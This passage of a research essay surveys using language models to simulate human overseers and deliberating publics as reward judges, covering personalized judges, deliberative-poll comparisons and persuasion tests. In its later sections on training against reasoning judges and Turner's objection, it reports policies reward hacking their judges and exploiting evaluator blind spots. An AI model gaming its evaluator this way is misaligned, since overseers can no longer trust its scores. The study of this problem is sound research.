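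Another model assigned the criteria score, which measures how well the rubric covers preferences the user had stated or a model had inferred. The 8-billion-parameter judge correctly predicted 72.7% of users' choices on one dataset and 65.3% on another, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a scalar model trained on all users' choices combined.

Reasoning alone contributed little. Telling the untrained model to think step by step raised its accuracy by only 0.7 and 0.5 points. In a version without the last stage of training, removing the criteria score lowered accuracy by about one point. Pooling some preferences across users still helped. Averaging 16 rubrics for the user gave 73.9% and 66.7%, and adding eight rubrics based on similar users raised this to 75.9% and 68.1%. Using only the similar users' rubrics gave 66.9% and 57.7%, so other people's preferences could not replace the user's own.

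In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or neutral. The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. With eight of a person's verdicts and explanations in the prompt, the best judge matched that person's verdict on harmlessness 58.1% of the time, up from 48.2% without them. On helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. Including explanations helped more than giving verdicts alone, which suggests that the explanations add information about the person.

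Averaged over all the set-ups, though, the method did not reliably beat always guessing the label a person uses most. In the hardest cases, where the annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted the annotator's label about 36% of the time. He and colleagues count this as real individual insight, since a judge that followed the majority would score zero on these cases. However, random guessing among three options would score 33%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did no better overall than the other models they tried.

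Both teams tested their judges on other choices that the same people made in the same period. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) likewise defines its target as an annotator's past labels and explanations. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask their annotators to judge the same pairs again later, which would have shown how well any judge could be expected to do.

### Asking the same people again

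Two studies of simulated people did include such a retest, although neither trained a reward model. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and asked how new facts, such as a rule that camera footage be kept for only two days, would change their opinions. Thirteen participants with usable data answered again after 14 days. Their answers matched their earlier ones about 85% of the time, both on their current views and on how new facts would change them. Answers about change counted as matching if they were within one or two points on the scale.

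The best models scored 78% on predicting people's current views but only 69% on predicting changes in those views. On changes, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort scored 67.1%, slightly below the 67.6% of Llama 3.3, an ordinary chat model. The models' usual mistake was to predict that people would keep their views. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone's view would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of the change. This is a serious weakness in a simulated overseer, because deliberation matters most when it changes the overseer's verdict.

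Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and survey answers. It matched their answers on 72.8% of questions from a long-running social survey, compared with 60.4% when given only demographic facts. Two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The methods ranked the same when the simulations were scored against these later answers.

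This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a simulation against a person's later judgment. But the participants had not spent the two weeks deliberating. The retest measures how stable their answers were, and a hasty opinion can be as stable as a considered one.

### From individual verdicts to one reward

A developer who trains a single policy for many people still has to choose how to combine their verdicts. Blair and colleagues argue that separate judges at least make this choice explicit. Suppose three people's judges give answer A scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and give answer B 0.6 each. Averaging favours A, by 0.7 to 0.6, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person favours B. A reward model trained on pooled labels also settles such conflicts, but without requiring anyone to choose a rule.

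But simulating individuals well does not guarantee a realistic group. Park and colleagues found that even their interview-and-survey simulations varied only 87% as much as the real participants. The simulated people's answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated, at 0.21 on average compared with 0.12 among the participants. A panel of simulated overseers with the same faults would contain too few people with unusual views or unexpected combinations of views, and a rule meant to protect the least satisfied person would not cover those left out.

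## Simulated deliberation compared with real deliberative polls

The simulated people described so far answered alone, whereas jurors listen to each other before they vote. Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) describes a plan to simulate that exchange as well. Scott Alexander has discussed this plan.

### Leike's proposal

Leike was concerned with questions on which reasonable people disagree even with the same information, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. Technology companies mostly settle these questions themselves. Leike's alternative starts from the "mini-public", a randomly chosen group of citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. A fairly representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It could write the principles for an AI system, but it couldn't apply them to every answer that needs a score in training.

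Under the plan, a developer first collects difficult questions about values, then pays people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of AI assistants, and records everything. The developer next trains a model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and formative experiences. Finally, copies of the model with different backgrounds debate a new question, and their views are combined into an answer by a vote or a negotiated compromise. Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT that would let a user contest an answer by starting a simulated debate, which the user could read or join. If the debate went against ChatGPT, people could review the case and add it to the training data.

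Leike considered three ways to check such a simulation. One is to measure how well the model predicts participants' exact words, but this is not very informative because the phrasing hardly matters. Another is to ask participants how well the model represents them. The third, which is the most informative and the most expensive, is to compare the simulated group's decision with a real group's. Leike wanted developers to keep making this comparison. He also acknowledged that getting simulated people to learn and change their minds during a debate was technically hard.

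Leike cited *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, as a first step. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepMind project, came closer to the plan by fine-tuning models to stand in for people who had taken part in recorded sessions. In each session, three to five British participants wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it.

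Jarrett's team argues that a stand-in need not copy a person's words, as long as the group reaches equally good outcomes. Let ω be the outcome with the real participants, ω′ the outcome with stand-ins, and Q a function that gives each outcome's value to the participants. The error is then the largest distance between

E[Q(ω)] and E[Q(ω′)]

over a range of decision procedures and of functions Q. A stand-in that gave quite different reasons from the person would still be perfect by this measure if the outcomes were worth the same. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that training such stand-ins is feasible. But the participants in their sessions never saw each other's opinions or criticisms, and nobody stated a second opinion at the end, so the records don't show who changed their mind.

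Deliberative polls record what a group of people thinks after deliberating. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, bring them together in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Then they repeat the survey. The second set of answers shows what the public might think if it had the time and resources to study the issue, and is one of the best available measurements of a group's considered verdict.

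Predicting how participants' answers change between the two surveys is a harder test of a simulation than predicting their final answers. A model can learn from its training data what Republicans tend to think about immigration, and predict their answers without simulating any thought. To predict how the same people will revise their answers after several days of reading and arguing, it needs some understanding of what changes their minds.

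### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the results.

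Jang's team sampled 498 of the individual records that the organisers had published from the first survey, matching the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. For each record, they told a model the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their view on the reactors, and had it answer as that person. These simulated citizens, or agents, chose a side, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and chose again. They then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. Each agent spoke for two to four sentences per round and stated its position privately after each round.

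The team also ran a "sealed monologue" control, in which the same agents spoke for three rounds but each could see only its own earlier remarks. The figures below are the percentages in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
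| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The models started between 29% and 89%, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's decision. Reading the summaries made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors but made five of the six models less favourable. The debates then moved two of the models by another 18 points, while the panel's share hardly changed during its three-day session.

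Hearing from other agents made little difference. The sealed monologues ended within 9 points of the debates for every model, and for four of the six models they ended closer to the real panel than the debates did. The team found the same pattern on other Korean policy questions, where each group of six agents started evenly split. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, but in five of the six models, debates and monologues ended on average less than half an agent apart.

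The transcripts did not reveal this problem. Two other models rated the debates on how well the speakers justified their views, considered the common good and respected each other. The sealed monologues scored at least as high on all three measures. Debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high as those in which nearly half did on everything except the common good. Anyone reading a judge's chain of thought has the same difficulty detecting the problem.

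The agents' positions depended heavily on what they had supposedly said themselves. Jang's team gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In the policy debates, about half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides without a reminder of their starting position, but none did with a one-line reminder. Real people also stick to positions they have stated and discount what strangers tell them, and the team had no human figures for the same experiment. Still, most people probably wouldn't drop their view on nuclear power because somebody told them they had just argued the opposite.

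Memory of the real outcome doesn't explain the models' behaviour. When asked directly, all six correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming construction. When the team gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

### What the Shin-Kori percentages leave out

The panel's published shares exclude undecided people, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the start and 3.3% at the end. This exclusion makes it look as though deliberation did almost nothing. Multiplying the shares by the proportion who had chosen a side gives the following figures for the whole panel.

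| | Resume | Halt | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| After deliberation | 57.2% | 39.5% | 3.3% |

About a third of the panel therefore went from having no view to having one, and these new supporters split between the two sides in nearly the same proportions as the existing ones. A simulation could get the headline figure almost right without modeling any of this change. Assuming that the initial 57.0% stayed fixed gives a final error of 2.2 points, compared with 10.1 points for the best model after debate.

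Excluding undecided respondents also biases the first comparison slightly against the models. The panel's starting figure leaves these respondents out, but the models' starting figures include the agents that represented them, because the main survey forced every agent to choose a side. By the end, too few people were undecided for this to matter much, and the models' figures were still far from the panel's.

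Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could reserve judgment. Before the debates, the share of agents that did so ranged from 11% (GPT-6-sol) to 67% (GPT-6-luna). Afterward, it fell to between 0% and 27%. Most models thus reproduced people's general tendency to make up their minds, but not how many did so or which side they took.

In another version, the team told each agent which side its respondent had chosen in the first survey. The final shares moved closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, mainly because the agents stayed on the side they had been given. Among agents whose own answer differed from their respondent's, at least 88% ended on the respondent's side. This version improves the result by giving the agents part of the answer, so it provides little evidence about whether they deliberate as people do.

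Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about reasoning judges. The team switched off the models' long reasoning. The agents still wrote out arguments before choosing, and their private monologues resembled a short chain of thought, but these contained only a few sentences per round. The real panel also had expert presentations, time for questions, and moderators, which the agents lacked. The organisers never released individual records from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether a particular agent changed its position when the respondent it simulated did.

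The agents' personal details were also thin. Leike had wanted a page or two on each person's life because people with the same demographic details often disagree. *Habermas Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a DeepMind system for finding common ground, suggests that training on data from real participants can help considerably. It describes a small reward model, trained on participants' rankings of group statements, that predicted those rankings significantly better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was only prompted with the person's opinion. Jang and colleagues also only prompted their models, so their results are evidence against prompting more than against Leike's plan to train on recorded deliberation.

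Jang's team suggests a more modest use for such debates: showing people arguments they might not have considered. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons each in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and by the end about three-quarters of them had given reasons for both sides. An overseer could read these reasons before reaching a verdict. However, the team had no record of the arguments real citizens made, so it couldn't check whether the agents' arguments covered them.

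### America in One Room

In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared how these voters' views changed with how simulated voters' views changed. They gave each simulated voter 13 personal details, such as age, party and income, and asked it to answer questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They then repeated the questions with balanced briefing material in the prompt. GPT-5.1 simulated all 526 people on 72 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated all 526 on 20 questions, and three other models each simulated 100 people on the same 20 questions.

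The clearest differences came from five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Four are hostile, such as "They just don't know enough". The fifth is friendlier and grants that the other side has good reasons, though not the best ones. Wali and Tayyab average the changes in agreement with all five and treat a positive average as an increase in hostility.

| | Published average change | Average with the friendly statement reversed |
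|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | – |

According to the published figures, real voters became slightly less hostile. The voters simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, and DeepSeek's hardly changed.

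That last comparison is misleading. Real voters became more charitable, as their agreement with the friendly statement rose by 1.01 points, but the published average counts this rise as extra hostility. The right-hand column reverses the sign for that statement so that every number measures hostility. The human change is then three times as large, and Gemini's is about twice the human change instead of 6.5 times. The ratios for Claude and Llama would also fall to around two if their answers to the friendly statement changed as little as Gemini's did. GPT-5.1 still moved in the wrong direction for simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents.

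The wording of the questions also affected the results. The models saw one question at a time, without the context that tells someone filling in the whole survey who "those people" are. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party instead and left out independents, Gemini's change shrank to −0.34 and GPT-5.1's to +0.24. The two models differed more on questions about the simulated voter's own party. GPT-5.1's voters became much less critical of it (−1.09), while Gemini's became more critical (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models follow stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing, though they acknowledge that answers alone can't show what happens inside a model.

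Their most revealing control replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party. The authors take this as evidence that political content causes GPT-5.1's unusual reaction, since the two models behave alike without it. But these articles give no reason to think better of political opponents, so much of a simulated change of mind may come from putting any text before the question. As with the sealed monologues, a simulation can appear to respond to an argument when the same change would have happened without it. Compared with this control, the political briefing made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61.

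Averages also don't show how much individuals moved. On these five statements, a real voter's answer typically shifted by about two points in one direction or the other, and most of these shifts cancelled out. DeepSeek's simulated voters moved less than one point in 97% of cases, while real voters did so in about a quarter. Yet DeepSeek came closest to the human result on the published averages because its simulated voters' answers barely changed.

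### The effect of meeting other people

Besides reading a briefing, the real voters took part in moderated small-group discussions and heard competing experts, so the measured changes in their attitudes include the effect of meeting political opponents face to face. Wali and Tayyab describe the two interventions as identical when they introduce their method, but list this difference among its limitations. It matters most for hostility to the other party, which spending an afternoon with friendly opponents might well reduce even if reading a document wouldn't.

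Hewitt and colleagues' own experiment gives some support to this idea. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with a chatbot for about ten minutes on average, using 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. People's average views tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls, and the team found no such pattern in a control group that talked to a chatbot about travel. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations did not narrow it. The spread of opinions grew slightly after the conversations, though this growth did not differ significantly from the control group's. Information and arguments thus seem to produce part of a deliberative poll's effect, while bringing people closer together may depend on them meeting each other. The difference could equally be due to time, since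 a ten-minute chat is much shorter than a weekend of study.

Wali and Tayyab partly made up for the missing discussion by adding written remarks from other simulated participants to the prompt. GPT-5.1's increase in hostility fell from 0.50 to 0.17, so the missing discussion may explain some of its error. But with the same remarks, Gemini's change, which was already too large, grew to 18 times the human change by the published measure. Adding remarks is therefore not a correction that a developer could apply to every simulated panel.

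### Which arguments change people's minds

A long deliberative session combines so many influences that it's hard to tell what a simulation got wrong. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied single replies instead. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They had eight models play the poster and judge every reply separately.

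The models did little better than guessing. They were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies. Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which here equals

κ = 2a − 1,

where a is the share of correct judgments, because exactly half the replies had succeeded. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a κ of 0.18, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Some models were too stubborn and others too easily convinced. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted far more replies than it wrongly rejected, while the Chinese model GLM-4.7 did the reverse.

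People and models agreed on some things, such as favouring longer replies and replies with links to sources. But replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. They agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so polling several models wouldn't remove the error. Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, since a poster can ignore a good reply or never read it, for reasons no model could infer from the text.

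The finding about new ideas is the most worrying one for a reasoning judge. Deliberation is valuable largely because it raises considerations the overseer hadn't thought of, such as the air pressure on Everest. A simulated overseer that responds best to arguments resembling what it already believes would tend to miss the points where a real overseer would change their mind.

### Tests with long reasoning

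There is little evidence on whether long reasoning would close these gaps. Jang's team switched reasoning off. Wali and Tayyab disabled it for GPT-5.1, ran the other four models without it, and in their main experiment allowed only a number as the answer. In one additional run, they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step. This reduced the share of questions on which it moved in the opposite direction from people from 40% to zero in one comparison. The size of its changes fell only from 6.5 to 5.7 times the human change by the published measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an older model, and prompting it to reason is a weak substitute for training it to do so.

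In the HugAgent study, GPT-5.1 reasoned at length but predicted changes of view no better than an ordinary chat model. However, the study did not observe people deliberating.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compares models with their thinking mode on and off while one AI agent tries to persuade another. Thinking made the listeners harder to persuade, lowering the share who gave in by an average of 3.4 percentage points in one set of tests and 10.4 in another. This might help a simulation that overreacts, as most of the Shin-Kori agents did to the summaries. It might also keep simulated people undecided, whereas a third of the real panel made up their minds. The experiment included no people, so we can't tell whether the thinking models resist bad arguments in particular or arguments in general.

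No study appears to have compared models that reason at length with people before and after a deliberative poll. Neither poll comparison involved training a reward model or having the simulated citizens score a chatbot's answers. Their evidence is therefore about whether language models can simulate a deliberating public, and it applies to reward models only if developers build those models from similar simulations.

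America in One Room's public records include each participant's answers before and after deliberation, which would allow a better test of individual changes. A developer could train a judge on some of the participants, let it reason at length, and see whether it predicts which of the others changed their minds. Because participants answered only twice, this test would not show what changed their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes recording people's beliefs repeatedly during a conversation and comparing them with those of a simulated listener that keeps its own running estimate. With such records, researchers could see whether a judge reverses its position at the same argument as the person it simulates.

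## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge

Nearly all the judges described so far graded fixed answers. A policy in training changes its answers to raise its score, so it soon writes answers unlike any that developers tested the judge on. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 experiment, summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They trained a policy on one reward model and tracked how its answers scored on another, a fixed "gold" model that stood in for human annotators. The gold score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, then declined.

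Those reward models wrote no reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with judges that reason at length. The team, from Meta and Yale, is separate from the DeepSeek team led by another Liu.

### A large model in the overseer's place

The gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at high effort about each answer and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then learned from about 164,000 of these scored answers.

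The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought as well as its score. The team then trained them further with GRPO, using the reward

r(s, ŝ) = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold-standard score, ŝ is the small judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. An invalid score earns −1. If gpt-oss-120b gives an answer 7 and the small judge gives it 5, the reward is 0.95. RM-R1 earned either +1 or −1, but here a near miss gets most of the credit. The formula still ignores the reasoning, so this stage is outcome-only training. Its main effect was on formatting. After the imitation stage, 5% to 10% of judgments were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping, and GRPO cut this to under 1%.

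Liu's team used the finished judges to train three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on prompts that the judges had not seen in training. To get a finer reward than a whole number, the team averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave it. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, and with a reasoning judge, half of the 64 processors ran only the judge. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

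### Judges that give only a score

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Penalising the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point did not help at any of the four strengths tried.

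Adding rubrics did not help either. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote specific criteria, and the 14-billion-parameter judge read them both while it was learning and while it was scoring the policy. The criteria did make the judge more accurate. The team measured accuracy with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and D_e is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. Multiplied by 100, as in the paper, perfect agreement is 100 and chance agreement is 0, so a value of 86 does not mean that the judges gave identical scores 86% of the time. Rubrics raised the untrained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9, and the trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. The policies trained on the more accurate judge hacked it all the same.

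### Judges that reason first

By contrast, policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak to have this effect. Policies trained on it also declined eventually, though less severely than those trained on a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

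The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium and high effort, then trained a judge with 8 billion parameters to reason in each style.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

The low-effort judge led to the worst reward hacking of the three. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge were better, especially those starting from Qwen2.5, but on average they were still worse than policies trained against the high-effort judge. Part of the low-effort judge's disadvantage may come from its smaller training set. The team kept only cases where gpt-oss-120b gave the same score as it had at high effort, which left 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and about 165,000 for each of the others.

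Extra reasoning had made little difference to how often most graders agreed with physicians or proof markers. Here, it affected how reliable the judge remained when a model was trained against it. However, the standard was another model's verdict at high reasoning effort, and a judge that reasons in the same way has an advantage in matching that verdict.

### Learning the reasoning or only the verdicts

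One comparison in the study comes closest to separating simulation from prediction. Liu's team trained a second set of reasoning judges with GRPO alone. These judges also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, but they learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores, not from its chains of thought. The table compares them with the judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

| Small judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Its policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
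|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasons first | Scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasons first | Reasoning and scores | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasons first | Scores | 86.0 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasons first | Reasoning and scores | 89.3 | High |

The two judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, yet only the one that had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. At 8 billion parameters, the gap in agreement is wider, so greater accuracy could explain more of the difference. But accuracy can't explain all the results in the table, because policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, 89.7, ended up reward hacking, while those trained with a judge less than a third of its size,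 with agreement of 85.9, did not.

The most likely explanation is that agreement was measured on answers unlike those the policies later produced. The 738 test cases came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and the policies moved far away from it. A judge that has learned only which scores to give can rely on features that go with high scores in familiar answers, while one that has learned how gpt-oss-120b reaches a score can apply that method to unfamiliar answers too. If so, the reasoning contains information about how gpt-oss-120b judges that can't be inferred from its scores on ordinary cases.

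Other explanations remain possible. A judge that imitates a chain of thought has hundreds of words to learn from in each case instead of a single digit, so the judges trained this way received more instruction. They may also have reasoned for longer than the judges trained on scores alone, and length mattered in its own right. The team could have tested whether the content of the reasoning was responsible by training a judge on equally long reasoning from a different model that reaches the same scores. They did run one control, in which Qwen3-4B served as the reasoning judge with no further training. The policies trained against it improved only slightly by gpt-oss-120b's standard, so the ability to reason at length was not enough by itself.

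### What the high scores were worth

The high scores came from answers that misled the large judge too.

To see how this can happen, let h be the overseer's considered verdict on an answer, g the gold-standard judge's score and v the small judge's score. Then

v = h + (g − h) + (v − g).

Training pushes up v, the training judge's score. The policy can raise v by writing a better answer, exploiting an error of the gold-standard judge, or exploiting a difference between the two judges. With the non-reasoning judges, v rose while g, the gold-standard judge's score, fell, so the gain came from differences between the judges. The judges that had learned the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, followed it closely enough that raising v also meant raising g. The policies raised both scores by finding errors that both judges made.

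A close simulation can therefore inherit the blind spots of the overseer it simulates. In this experiment the overseer was a model, gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers could tell something was wrong as soon as they read the answers. A person who considered the answers carefully would presumably have scored them lower than gpt-oss-120b did. A judge that simulated a person equally well might not have made these mistakes, but it would have inherited the person's, such as the respect for confident, well-organised text that led the hurried reader to prefer the wrong answer about Everest. Nobody has run the experiment with a careful human overseer in place of gpt-oss-120b, so we don't know how quickly a policy would find such weaknesses or how serious they would be.

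The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, so inheritance is not the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena Hard, where it compares each answer with one from another model. The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing questions, above Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The other two policies did not do as well on this benchmark. A Llama policy trained on a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult general requests, where o3 scored 86.8%.

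These results cast doubt on improvements measured only with model judges. Wang and colleagues used Arena Hard to show that a judge rewarded for its reasons trains better policies. Their gain may well be genuine, but an Arena Hard score alone can't establish that. Warning the judge is not a reliable fix. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already said to give very low marks to answers designed to win high ones, and rewriting the instructions several times did not help.

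### A contrary result from creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* appears to contradict Liu's team. Its gold-standard judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It was right on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts and then used to train policies to write stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training made stories like the winner more likely.

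Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold-standard judge. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated policy would win about two-thirds of comparisons. In five of the eight, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for the other policies.

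A more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy, even when the judge's design stayed the same. One reasoning judge produced a better-rated policy when used partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than when used later, at 82.3%.

The two studies' results may differ because their gold-standard judges worked differently. In the story experiment, the gold-standard judge gave verdicts without reasoning, so the smaller judges had no chain of thought to learn from. The reasoning judges there were trained only on verdicts, as were the judges in Liu's experiment whose policies ended up reward hacking. In both studies, the best policies came from judges that reached verdicts the same way the gold-standard judge did. This fits the idea that imitating a process carries over to unfamiliar answers better than matching its results. Because success went with resembling the gold-standard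 judge, neither study shows whether reasoning brings a judge closer to human judgment. The story researchers raise a similar worry, that their non-reasoning judges may have done well because they shared preferences with a non-reasoning gold-standard judge from the same model family.

The paper's own checks suggest caution. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from the policies trained on quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from such a policy at its peak opened with the same line. A human editor reading many of the stories would soon notice this, but a judge that sees only two at a time cannot detect the repetition across thousands.

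### Turner's objection to satisfying an evaluator

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this kind of failure is built into any design where an agent's goal is a high evaluation. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. He would behave the same way at first in either case. But as a son who cares about her evaluation becomes cleverer, he finds more ways to raise it that have nothing to do with work, and he has every reason to use them. A son who cares about working hard might also misjudge what counts as hard work, but he isn't looking for such mistakes.

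The statistical part of the argument, known as the optimiser's curse, is that searching through more answers selects more strongly for the judge's mistakes. If a judge scores equally good answers, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, it overrates the best-scoring of 10 answers by 1.5 points on average and the best-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2 points.

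Turner thinks the objection would hold even if the evaluator were a hypothetical genius who thought about every plan for a long time, so it applies directly to a simulated overseer. Turner names approval-directed agents such as Christiano's Arthur among the designs to give up. Turner allows that the problem is mild when an agent has only a few possible actions, but expects serious trouble once an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. An ordinary chatbot answer is that rich. Christiano warns of a version of the same danger, in which proposals distort their reader's judgment.

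Turner's argument is about what the finished agent is trying to achieve, not about using scores to train it. A reward changes the network without necessarily making the agent want rewards, so Liu's policies don't show that Turner is right about motives. Nobody knows whether those policies represent the judge's score as a goal, and they might have learned a habit that happened to score well. But the experiment does suggest that keeping the evaluator out of the agent's goals isn't enough for safety, because training led the policies to exploit the judge's errors whether or not they were trying to.

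Critics of the argument made a similar point when Turner published it. They said developers need accurate evaluations to reward the right behaviour during training and so give an agent good values. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for producing them, it will come to value pictures. On this view, exploitable evaluators and badly instilled values both result from the difficulty of judging a model's output correctly, which remains even if the agent's goal is not to get high evaluations. Turner replies that instilling values can tolerate more error, because an agent with slightly wrong values may still do mostly good things, whereas an agent that searches for the highest evaluation will find the worst error available.

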